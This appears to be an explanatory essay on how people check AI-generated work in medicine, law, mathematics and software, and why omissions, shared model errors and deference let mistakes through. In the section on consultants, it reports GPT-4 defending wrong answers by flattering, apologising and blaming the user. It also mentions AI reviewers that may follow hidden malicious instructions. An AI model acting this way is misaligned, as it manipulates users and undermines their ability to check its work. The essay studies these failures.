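Careful checking can also take as much time as a draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real responses and concluded that physicians may spend more time editing the drafts than writing their own. The scoping review also found inconsistent time savings in real pilots, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

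### Why omissions are harder to catch

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because there is nothing on the page to notice, which is also why Park and colleagues' readers often overlooked missing steps. The reader has to expect the missing fact or go and look for it. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that a fluent, coherent summary gives no sign that anything is missing. They cite a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which reviewers rated AI-written and physician-written narratives equal in overall quality. The AI versions contained more errors, most of which were omissions, and reviewers rated them potentially more harmful.

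A doctor can find false statements by looking up each of the draft's claims in the record, but to find omissions, the doctor has to start with the record and check whether each important fact appears in the draft. If the draft makes 15 claims and the record has 600 entries, finding false statements takes 15 comparisons, while finding omissions requires the doctor to consider all 600 entries and decide which ones matter.

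Mrs Lind's summary could pass a check of every claim without mentioning that she fell twice on the ward. Her next doctor would want to know this, because a fall is more dangerous for someone taking a blood thinner. Colson and Ballard's method starts from the claims in the text, so it can't reliably reveal what the text leaves out. A list of what every summary should contain, such as allergies, changes of medicine and test results still to come, would help with predictable omissions, but it would catch the falls only if falls were on it.

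The reasons for a treatment are especially easy to omit. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) analysed 64 Reddit discussions, mostly from forums for nurses and doctors. In one, a rehabilitation clinician described an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. It was well written and listed the patient's medicines, but it did not explain why the hospital had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers or a particular dose of an anticonvulsant, a drug used to prevent seizures. It also omitted whether the patient had ever had a seizure and whether anyone planned to reduce the dose.

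Every statement in such a summary could be true, but the next doctor would not know whether it was safe to stop the drug. Atiku and colleagues acknowledge that their finding about missing reasons rests mainly on this one discussion. The discussion shows how an omission can cause trouble but does not establish how often this happens.

They also examined discussions about sending newborn babies home from hospital, to learn what someone checking an AI-written summary would need to know. None of these discussions involved an AI tool that wrote discharge documents for newborns. In one, a parent recalled that a physician had wanted to remove a baby's feeding tube, but the nurses successfully argued for waiting one more day. If nobody records what the nurses noticed, an AI tool can't include it, and a reviewer can't find it even in the complete record. The reviewer would have to ask the nurses or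 the parents.

Links from each statement to the original note can make part of the check faster. Several clinicians in another discussion said such links were what made an AI record summary useful. One estimated that the tool had at least halved the time needed, even though they always read the summary, checked the details of consultations and added what was missing. But these links, like the pages that HANSEL opens, show only the sources the tool used, not those it ignored.

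Writing the document oneself may provide some protection. One physician gave up AI note-taking tools partly because writing notes was a time to organise and check clinical reasoning. Writing a summary also requires deciding what belongs in it, a decision already made when someone edits a draft.

### How lawyers review an answer

Lawyers reviewing an answer about a contract often deliberately look for omissions. For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers, each with at most five years' experience after qualifying, how they review another lawyer's work. One compares each sentence of the answer with the relevant part of the contract. Another lists the elements the answer should contain. If the contract has five exceptions, for example, this lawyer checks that the answer includes all five.

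A third lawyer, who was thinking of AI-generated answers, described the most detailed procedure:

1. Read the question and the answer, and ask whether the answer addresses the question directly.
2. Open each citation and compare the answer with the original text.
3. Search the rest of the contract for key words, in case the answer missed something.
4. Add any missing information, or rewrite the prompt if it caused the problem.
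5. Scroll through the whole contract once more to confirm that the answer covers every key point.

The remaining lawyer also considers how separate clauses and definitions affect each other, and whether the answer meets the client's needs.

This is more practical with a contract than with a patient's record, since a contract is usually one document that a lawyer can read from beginning to end. Keyword searches can still miss relevant clauses, which is one reason for the final read. For example, a search for "terminate" won't find a clause that allows either party to "bring this agreement to an end".

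Enguehard and colleagues used these accounts to design a scoring method that divides an answer into separate claims. Two of its measures are

correctness = correct claims / (correct claims + incorrect claims)

recall = correct claims / (correct claims + missing claims)

where only relevant claims count as correct. One of their examples concerns the payment terms in a service agreement. The answer makes two correct claims and one irrelevant claim, but leaves out the supplier's right to suspend services if the customer pays late. Its correctness is 2/2, or 100%, while its recall is 2/3, or 67%. A reviewer who only looked for false statements would give this answer full marks.

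The researchers then had two legal experts score 150 answers about contracts, each as a whole and claim by claim. The experts agreed about correctness on 77% of answers when they scored them as a whole and on 88% when they scored each claim. Their agreement on relevance, which also covered omissions, rose only from 53% to 54%. Splitting an answer into claims therefore seems to help reviewers agree on whether its content is correct, but not on whether anything is missing.

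Two reviewers can miss the same error, so their agreement doesn't prove they are accurate. The experts also rated whole answers on a five-point scale but gave claims simple labels, which could account for some of the difference. The four lawyers described the steps they take, but nobody observed whether they follow them under a deadline.

### Why public defenders doubt AI legal research

Legal research is harder to check than an answer about one contract, because the relevant sources may include any statute or court decision, and a later court can overturn an earlier one. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in US public defence, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer. The interviewees saw the most promise in using AI to sort through large amounts of digital evidence. They gave it a smaller role in legal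 research, with a person strictly checking everything. Most had not used AI for their work, so their doubts did not all come from direct experience.

In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that 85% of the defenders interviewed doubted that AI could reliably check legal research. In a test at New Jersey's public defender office, experienced defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from a chosen set of documents. It had access to relevant briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to a court, but 66% of its answers had problems. Some contained invented or incorrect citations, others missed legal subtleties, and others were incomplete or included irrelevant material, so the 66% is not a rate of false statements. Newer models may do better.

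The office instead chose a search tool that finds passages in its own past briefs. AI summarises each brief so that defenders can decide which to open, but they take the arguments and citations from the original text. A bad search result wastes a little of the defender's time, which is less serious than the false statement that a bad generated answer can put into a court filing.

### Three checks on a cited case

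A lawyer has to check that a cited case exists, that it supports the draft's claim, and that nothing decisive is missing. For example, an AI-drafted brief for a tenant might state, "Under *Harlow v. Penn*, a landlord who fails to register a deposit must repay three times the amount."

The lawyer looks up *Harlow v. Penn* in a legal database and finds it, with the right court and year. This takes about a minute and requires very little legal knowledge. Automated citation checkers are most useful for this step.

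The lawyer then reads the decision, which says that a judge may award up to three times the deposit. The draft misstates this maximum as a fixed penalty. The lawyer can find the error only by reading the relevant passage in context, and knowing that the case is real can make the lawyer less inclined to do so.

Finally, the lawyer looks for anything that would change the result. In a later appeal, the court held that a landlord who registers the deposit late, but before the tenant sues, owes no penalty. The landlord in this dispute did that, so the brief's argument would fail even if the lawyer corrected its description of *Harlow v. Penn*. This check has no clear end, because a search can always miss something relevant.

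The New Jersey office decided against a general search of court decisions partly because lawyers might rely on overturned law. Stammbach and colleagues cite an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. Commercial databases flag reversed decisions, but not every lawyer can afford one. A defender in Cheong's study had no subscription to Westlaw, a leading legal database, and used a free one provided by the state bar association.

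A filing can fail more than one of these checks. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a Massachusetts insurance dispute in which a federal judge found that a lawyer had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings (what courts decided on points of law) in three filings. The judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

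### Invented citations in court

By April 2026, according to Cheong and colleagues, one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified invented citations. They involved 509 lawyers, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases that year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau's count also includes AI-generated witness statements, so the two British figures aren't directly comparable.

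These counts can't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. They also leave out invented citations that no court noticed. They probably reveal far more about citations to nonexistent cases than about other errors, because an opponent can show within minutes that a case is missing from every database. A misleading description of a real case may look like an ordinary disagreement between lawyers, and a decision left out of a filing may never be noticed.

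Output from specialised legal tools still needs to be checked. Cheong and colleagues cite research in which AI tools from the legal publishers Lexis and Westlaw gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. These systems are now old, but the finding shows that connecting a tool to a legal database does not by itself make its answers correct.

Professional rules leave the responsibility with the lawyer. In Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association tells lawyers to check all AI output and supervise how others use AI tools. In a $21 million High Court case in London, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented. Bot Mutiny reports that the judge cautioned lawyers against using unchecked AI output.

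A federal magistrate judge in Delaware applied the duty to everyone involved in a brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that, after the court discovered authorities invented by AI, the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules. Two of them received $3,000 sanctions. The third, the local lawyer on the case, was not fined. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

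A lawyer close to a deadline may have time for only part of the check. If a brief cites 20 cases, looking them up at one minute each takes 20 minutes, but reading the decisions at 15 minutes each takes five hours. With one hour left, the lawyer can confirm that all 20 cases exist, but not that they all support the argument.

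## Handing part of the check to software and other AI models

A lawyer with an hour to check 20 citations could have software look up the cases and use the time saved to read the decisions. Developers and scientists divide the work in similar ways, and some now give part of the check to another AI model. The steps they can safely stop doing themselves depend on what each kind of check proves.

### What each kind of check establishes

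A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A rule checker checks fixed conditions, such as whether a report contains a serial number. A proof checker checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. An AI reviewer is a model that reads the work and comments on it.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What a person still has to judge |
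|---|---|---|
| Test | The program gave the expected result on these inputs | Whether the expected results are right and the inputs cover the cases that matter |
| Rule checker | The output meets the written conditions | Whether these are the right conditions, and anything they can't express |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement says what the author meant |
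| AI reviewer | The model raised no objection | Whether the model looked in the right place and could have recognised an error |

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) explain in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* why a passed check can mislead. An AI turns an author's claim into something a tool can run, such as a script or a formal theorem, which the researchers call the artefact. A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but can't show that the artefact matches the claim. For example, a statistics package may correctly report a significant difference even though the AI's script left out patients whom the author's paper counts. Developers overlook the same problem when they treat passing tests as proof that code is correct.

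### When a valid proof hides a wrong argument

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee of the four. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem is correct as written in Lean. But mathematicians usually write in ordinary language, and an AI model may translate their work into Lean.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example of how this can hide a mistake. The theorem is that

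p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. It is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative in that range. The researchers gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. At x = 0 this expression equals −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, and it found the right factors and produced a valid proof. Lean had confirmed the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

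The same thing can happen in research. OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time exists both as a paper and as Lean code. One step in the paper controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. This doesn't undermine the theorem that Lean checked, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's step is wrong. But anyone who wants to use the m + 4 version elsewhere has to check the paper's argument, because the Lean code doesn't prove that version.

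A translation that changes the theorem itself is worse. Eigner and colleagues mention a case in which "odd" became "prime" and the formal statement still compiled. No program can catch every such change. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving ambiguity in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. A mathematician can still compare one formal statement with its intended meaning, which usually takes far less time than checking the whole proof.

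### Fixing the claim before the tools run

In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues". A referee reading one manuscript a day would need almost three working years to read them all.

Eigner and colleagues published their framework for checking such results the following month. It leaves most of the work to software but reserves four decisions for a person:

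1. Before the tools run, state the claims and what would count as confirming them.
2. After the tools run, review how the software interpreted any ambiguous wording.
3. After an audit has compared each artefact with its claim, decide what to do about every mismatch.
4. At the end, accept or reject the verdicts and confirm the record of which decisions came from a person and which from the AI.

The list of claims stays fixed during the run so the AI can't swap a claim for an easier one. The AI writes each tool's version from the original wording, because copying from another tool's code could spread a misreading. It then translates each version back into a plain sentence so a person can compare it with the claim. The audit also changes one assumption or number at a time and repeats the check. If the check still passes after a change that should matter, it didn't test that part of the claim.

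Eigner and colleagues tried the tools on the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Only the claim's author can say which was intended. Lean and the Wolfram Language refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB could settle neither.

This trial covered just two claims and did not include the audit. Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many mismatches their framework finds or how long it takes. The same AI model wrote the versions for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time.

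### Listing what nobody checked

*Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (Hashimoto and Tomai, 2026) describes a team of nine AI agents that ran 100 analyses of published measurements on thermoelectric materials, which convert heat into electricity. The analyses produced 4,632 files, too many to check by hand, so Hashimoto and Tomai used other AI models to check them.

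A table in their supplement lists how they used AI at each step and what they checked themselves. They read the whole paper, but only one of the five answers that their question-answering system gave in a demonstration. They also read a list of 30 statements that an AI had audited, but they did not compare the statements with the source records. The entry for the supplementary data files is blank, which means they did not check that step.

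The AI checks found a serious mistake. The agents had not multiplied some values by temperature, which left them in the wrong unit, and Claude missed this when it traced the five answers back to the records. A model from OpenAI spotted the problem, and a wider search found it in 6 of the 12 analyses that predicted the same property. Removing the faulty values hardly changed the prediction models' accuracy scores. But in the data for one analysis, the average advantage of nanostructured iron silicide over the ordinary material fell from 69% to about 36%.

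A second model was useful here, but it wasn't fully independent because Claude had written its instructions and chosen its input. Hashimoto and Tomai warn that agreement between models doesn't establish that a result is correct. Their table doesn't make the unchecked steps more reliable, but it shows readers which results they may want to check before using them.

### How well AI finds bad legal citations

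To learn how much of a lawyer's check AI can do, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a benchmark of 1,300 short texts. One thousand are excerpts from US appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers put errors into half of these. The other 300 are AI-written summaries of what courts decided, of which only 42 are correct. The benchmark covers five kinds of error:

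- The cited case does not exist.
- The case name and the reference belong to different cases.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quotation differs from the original.
- The text misstates what the court decided.

Precision is the share of a system's flags that point to real errors. Recall is the share of all errors that the system flags, which is the same as its detection rate. The F1 score combines them:

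F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system can't do well by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious error. The two leading systems had very different strengths on the 390 test texts. The last column is calculated from their precision and recall.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms per 100 errors in the texts |
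|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | about 20 |
| GPT-5 in the researchers' agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% | about 122 |

Claude Code has the best F1 score, but a lawyer might prefer GPT-5 because missing an invented case can lead to a fine, while dismissing a false alarm may take a few minutes.

GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated decisions, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Page numbers are often available only in paid databases, and about a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or lacked page numbers. Limited access also caused false alarms. CourtListener, a free database, returned nothing for 132 genuine citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 flagged fewer partly because it more often looked for evidence elsewhere.

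False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are faulty. If Claude Code flagged correct citations at the same rate in a set of 1,000 where only 20 were wrong, it would find about 13 of the errors and raise about 63 false alarms, so only one flag in six would be right.

None of the five kinds of error covers a case that a higher court has since overturned, and CourtListener doesn't record whether a decision is still good law. So a system with a perfect score could still miss the later appeal that defeats the tenant's argument in the *Harlow v. Penn* example.

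### Different checks for different parts of a report

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a document checker developed with one expert who assesses damaged medical devices for German courts and insurers. An AI model drafts sections of the expert's reports. Before the model starts, fixed rules confirm that the necessary information is there. Afterwards, the tool compares dates, serial numbers and other exact values in the draft with the source material. It accepts a date in a different format but flags a serial number that doesn't match.

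The tool can't compare whole sentences that precisely, so it calculates how similar they are to the source in wording and meaning. This check is weaker because very similar sentences can have opposite meanings, such as "Water damaged the pump" and "Water did not damage the pump." In tests, the tool caught 83% of wrong exact values and 72% of invented statements, but only 65% of missing statements. Missing steps were also the hardest flaw for people to notice in AI explanations.

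The expert then wrote three reports with the system and three without it. With the system, writing took half as long and document searches took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long, so the total time fell by 30%. Six reports by one person are too few to predict how much time other people would save, and Sigloch and Benzmüller did not measure whether the expert relied too much on the drafts.

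### Choosing which decisions to show the user

Some of an agent's decisions aren't errors but still need the user's approval. For example, leaving incomplete records out of an analysis may be reasonable, but it changes which people the result describes. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether eight AI models could pick out such decisions in software projects. They made three benchmarks with 100 examples each:

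- **SpecGAP:** The researchers deleted requirements from a project's description. The model had to find important behaviour in the code that the description no longer covered.
- **SilentSwap:** They made five changes to each project so that the code no longer matched its description but still passed the existing tests. One change might make a program count answers with similar meanings when it should count only exact matches.
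- **FeedbackTrace:** They took real coding sessions in which the user had objected to an agent's decision. The model saw only what happened before the objection and had to identify that decision.

Models using a tool that organised the evidence into a graph achieved best scores, out of 1, of 0.56 for finding the missing requirements, 0.73 for explaining the changed behaviour and 0.52 for identifying the decision that the user objected to. Without the tool, the best scores were 0.49, 0.69 and 0.51. Two other AI models did the scoring, so the results themselves depend on AI reviewers.

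Long sessions were harder. Without the graph, three of the models pointed to at least one relevant piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but only 42% of the longest third. Users need the most help with long sessions because they can't easily read them. FeedbackTrace includes only decisions that users noticed and disliked, so it can't measure how well a model would find the ones users overlook.

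### The dispute over ending human code review

In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Monperrus argues that agents have made mandatory human review of most code obsolete. Reviewers have never been good at finding deep errors, and AI-written code makes this worse because they approve it when it looks plausible and passes the tests. Agents also produce code faster than people can read it; at one company, He and colleagues found that each reviewer's workload roughly doubled. Monperrus proposes that independent agents review routine changes and that people approve only changes that are high-risk, involve new architecture or fall under regulation.

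The essay relies on earlier research and has no new data. Much of its evidence shows that agents can fix reported bugs, but a reviewer has to notice bugs that nobody has reported. Even if people review code badly, agents may not do it better. Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may silently approve a fault, miss the same kinds of faults as the model that wrote the code, or follow malicious instructions hidden in the code.

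*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, October 2026) describes a workflow similar to the one Monperrus recommends. A woman with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a healthcare practice's platform for scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes. She couldn't review the code herself, so a separate agent, which had not seen the development conversation, reviewed each change. Other agents sometimes audited larger parts of the system. She tried out changes in a private copy, and nothing went live without her approval.

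The reviews and earlier failures helped her build a large set of checks. When she confirmed a problem, an agent fixed it, looked for similar ones, and often added a test. Ferris and Bonilla later compared the checks with four outside lists of security concerns that hadn't been used to create them. The checks addressed 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. This shows that they covered many of the right topics, but it doesn't show whether each check worked.

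The failures that Ferris and Bonilla describe in detail were in the supervising software:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks stopped reporting and 76 of the other 80 passed, such a report would show 95%.
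- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

The operator could judge a web page by using it, but she depended on software to check whether a backup worked. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. The team checked tests by recreating a fault and confirming that the test failed.

This case shows that Monperrus's proposal still leaves work for people. Someone has to confirm that the automatic checks are still running and that they measure the right thing, and limit what those checks can do when they are wrong. The case doesn't refute the proposal, because Monperrus would keep human approval for regulated software like this platform. It also has no comparison group, so nobody knows whether human reviewers would have found more faults.

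### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Monperrus suggests reducing mistakes by requiring several AI reviewers to agree. As with developers who compare two agents' answers, the benefit depends on how often the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose one model wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims and another accepts a share p₂. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

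where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an example in which one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.5%. If the weaker model repeats every mistake the better one makes, both will accept 5%, and the second opinion adds no protection.

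Real models fall between these extremes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their answers. At that correlation, about 2.1% of false claims would get past both models in the example. The weaker model would catch 57% of the better one's mistakes, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

Choosing models from different families helped little. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that infer a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second reviewer may therefore help more than one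 chosen only because it comes from another company.

Better models don't necessarily solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models that share a developer or architecture. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models grading work against written criteria repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge, and more expensive versions did the same. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

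Models may share errors because they learned from similar data or because they received the same ambiguous request. For example, two models might both count units in the November returns when the seller wanted a count of products.

Asking models opposite questions can expose some of the errors they share. For example, someone could ask two models whether 61 is larger than 72, and separately whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they contradict themselves, so even someone who doesn't know the answer can tell that they have made the same mistake. But if both say that 61 is larger and deny that it is smaller, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of the models' answers, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the data.

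A check that brings in new evidence can catch the remaining errors. A developer can run the program, and a lawyer can open the court decision. For the November returns, the analyst can ask the seller what "items" means.

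## Why professionals check less than they intend, or give way

A professional who doubts an AI's answer can look for new evidence, but it is quicker to ask the AI whether it is sure. When management consultants asked, they often got a longer argument for the same answer. Many others never raise a doubt, for reasons that range from trust in the tool to having a daily quota to meet.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

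Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined how GPT-4 replied to 72 consultants who tried to validate its suggestions.

When consultants challenged GPT-4, it tended to keep its recommendation and argue harder for it. At first it added supporting statistics. If a consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort. After more challenges, it combined claims about its own credibility with more calculations and friendly talk of what "we" could achieve. One reply blamed the user: "it seems you did not provide any financial data." The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". According to MIT Sloan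 Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, GPT-4 also flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't requested. Such replies can wear down even a sceptical reader, because each new figure also needs checking.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the study included 244 consultants. If the 72 who challenged GPT-4 were among them, they made up about 30% of the group. The rest may have accepted its answer or checked it without telling the chatbot.

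*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a randomised experiment at BCG that appears to have used the same task, and its two GPT-4 groups also total 244 people. The consultants received a spreadsheet that looked complete, but details in interviews with company insiders changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion without careful guidance.

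| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Average coherence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so they can attribute the lower accuracy to GPT-4. But they did not randomise how GPT-4 replied to challenges, and some consultants may have gone wrong because they never read the interviews closely, not because GPT-4 persuaded them. To measure the effect of persuasion, researchers would have to give some consultants GPT-4's usual replies and others a neutral list of evidence, then compare their decisions. Another danger is that the groups with AI wrote recommendations that were rated more coherent, even though those groups were wrong more often.

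Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023, which is a fair point, since newer models may concede more readily or argue more skilfully. Downes also objects that the task may not have a correct answer. This objection is weaker, because 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the same brand as the task's designers, although people trained at one firm may interpret such cases similarly. Finally, Downes points out that a model asked to validate its answer is designed to respond as a person would. A calculation it gives in reply can therefore be an ordinary justification, even if researchers classify it as an appeal to logic.

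### Why a defence is not independent evidence

Suppose the spreadsheet shows that sportswear is the fastest-growing brand, but an interview reveals that the growth came from a single contract that has since ended. GPT-4 overlooks the interview and recommends sportswear. When the consultant asks whether it is sure, it calculates profit margins and compares the brand with its competitors. These figures may all be correct, but they come from the same spreadsheet, so the consultant will find the mistake only by opening the interview notes.

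A model's defence of its answer is informative only if the model defends right answers more often, or more convincingly, than wrong ones. A model that changes its answer whenever it is challenged is no more useful, because it will change correct answers too. The consultant could instead ask the chatbot which passage in the interviews supports the forecast, then read that passage and those around it to judge whether they do.

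The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat and suggest that companies use separate AI models as critics. A critic given only the spreadsheet and the recommendation will probably miss the ended contract too. Someone has to realise that the interview notes matter and include them.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during 555 of them (59%). Critical thinking included setting goals and improving prompts as well as checking the output.

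For each task, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each additional point of confidence in the AI was associated with roughly half the odds of critical thinking (a log-odds coefficient of −0.69), which is the difference between a 59% chance of thinking critically and a chance of about 42%. The odds were 30% higher for each point of confidence in doing the task without AI, and 36% higher for each point of confidence in evaluating the output.

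These associations don't prove that confidence makes people careless. It can be sensible to spend less effort on a task that the AI does well, and Lee and colleagues did not know which outputs were correct. Thinking critically may also reduce people's confidence in the AI by leading them to find mistakes.

Participants also explained in their own words what got in the way:

| Reason | Participants who mentioned it |
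|---|---|
| They trusted and relied on the AI | 83 |
| They didn't know how to improve the response | 72 |
| They had difficulty inspecting the response, for example because they lacked knowledge of the subject | 58 |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 |
| They lacked time | 44 |
| It wasn't part of their job | 11 |

These reasons need different remedies. A warning about AI errors may help someone who trusts the tool too much, but not someone who can't tell whether a translation is correct. One marketer left the checking to colleagues in another part of the team. This is reasonable if they know they are responsible for it, but an error can easily get through if each side expects the other to check.

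In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested deference to AI in a randomised experiment where education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either an AI or a person. PsyPost reports that when the score was too harsh, the unfairness left after the experts' corrections was 22% larger if they thought the score came from an AI. When the score was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference. The same reviewer may therefore correct some AI errors well but defer to others, in this case the ones that hurt students.

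Too much self-confidence can also be a problem. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes a fact-checking experiment in which people used AI too little, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. A confident expert may check an answer carefully or reject it unchecked.

### Feeling competent without being so

An AI's clear explanation can leave people feeling that they understand a subject better than they do. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 participants at European universities used one of four assistants to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. People with the standard assistant reported high understanding but learned the least. Those who received guided hints learned the most, without a proportional rise in frustration.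 Another assistant gave explanations in the voice of the student's more knowledgeable future self. It took more mental effort to use, but its users judged their own understanding most accurately.

This experiment measured learning, not error detection. It is relevant to checking because people who overrate their understanding have less reason to look further, and may not recognise an error if they do. An accountant who has just read a smooth summary of a new tax rule might approve a calculation that breaks that rule.

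Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute in three waves over six months. The waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some of whom left or joined between waves. On four maths problems of increasing difficulty, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8%. On the hardest problem, participants' belief that they were right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. They were less sure they could prove their answers.

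This was a pilot with no control group and no statistical tests, so it can't show that AI caused the overconfidence. The first three accuracy figures come from groups of 21 people and the last from a group of 23, so they may not describe the same people. The gap between believing an answer and being able to prove it is worth studying in larger groups, especially among professionals with more at stake.

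### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that whether people stopped trusting an assistant that kept making mistakes depended on whether they learned the right answers. In the main procedure, participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers controlled whether the assistant argued for right or wrong answers in the first four conversations, and used the fifth to test the effect of its record.

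| | Assistant with a helpful record | Assistant with an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | Persuaded them 67% of the time | Persuaded them 21% of the time |
| Participants received no feedback | Persuaded them 38% of the time | Persuaded them 48% of the time |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference. Participants tended to trust the AI from the start, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence of its mistakes. True arguments had an advantage over false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. Conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the AI's answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading them. These findings make it more plausible, but don't prove, that GPT-4's replies swayed some of the BCG consultants.

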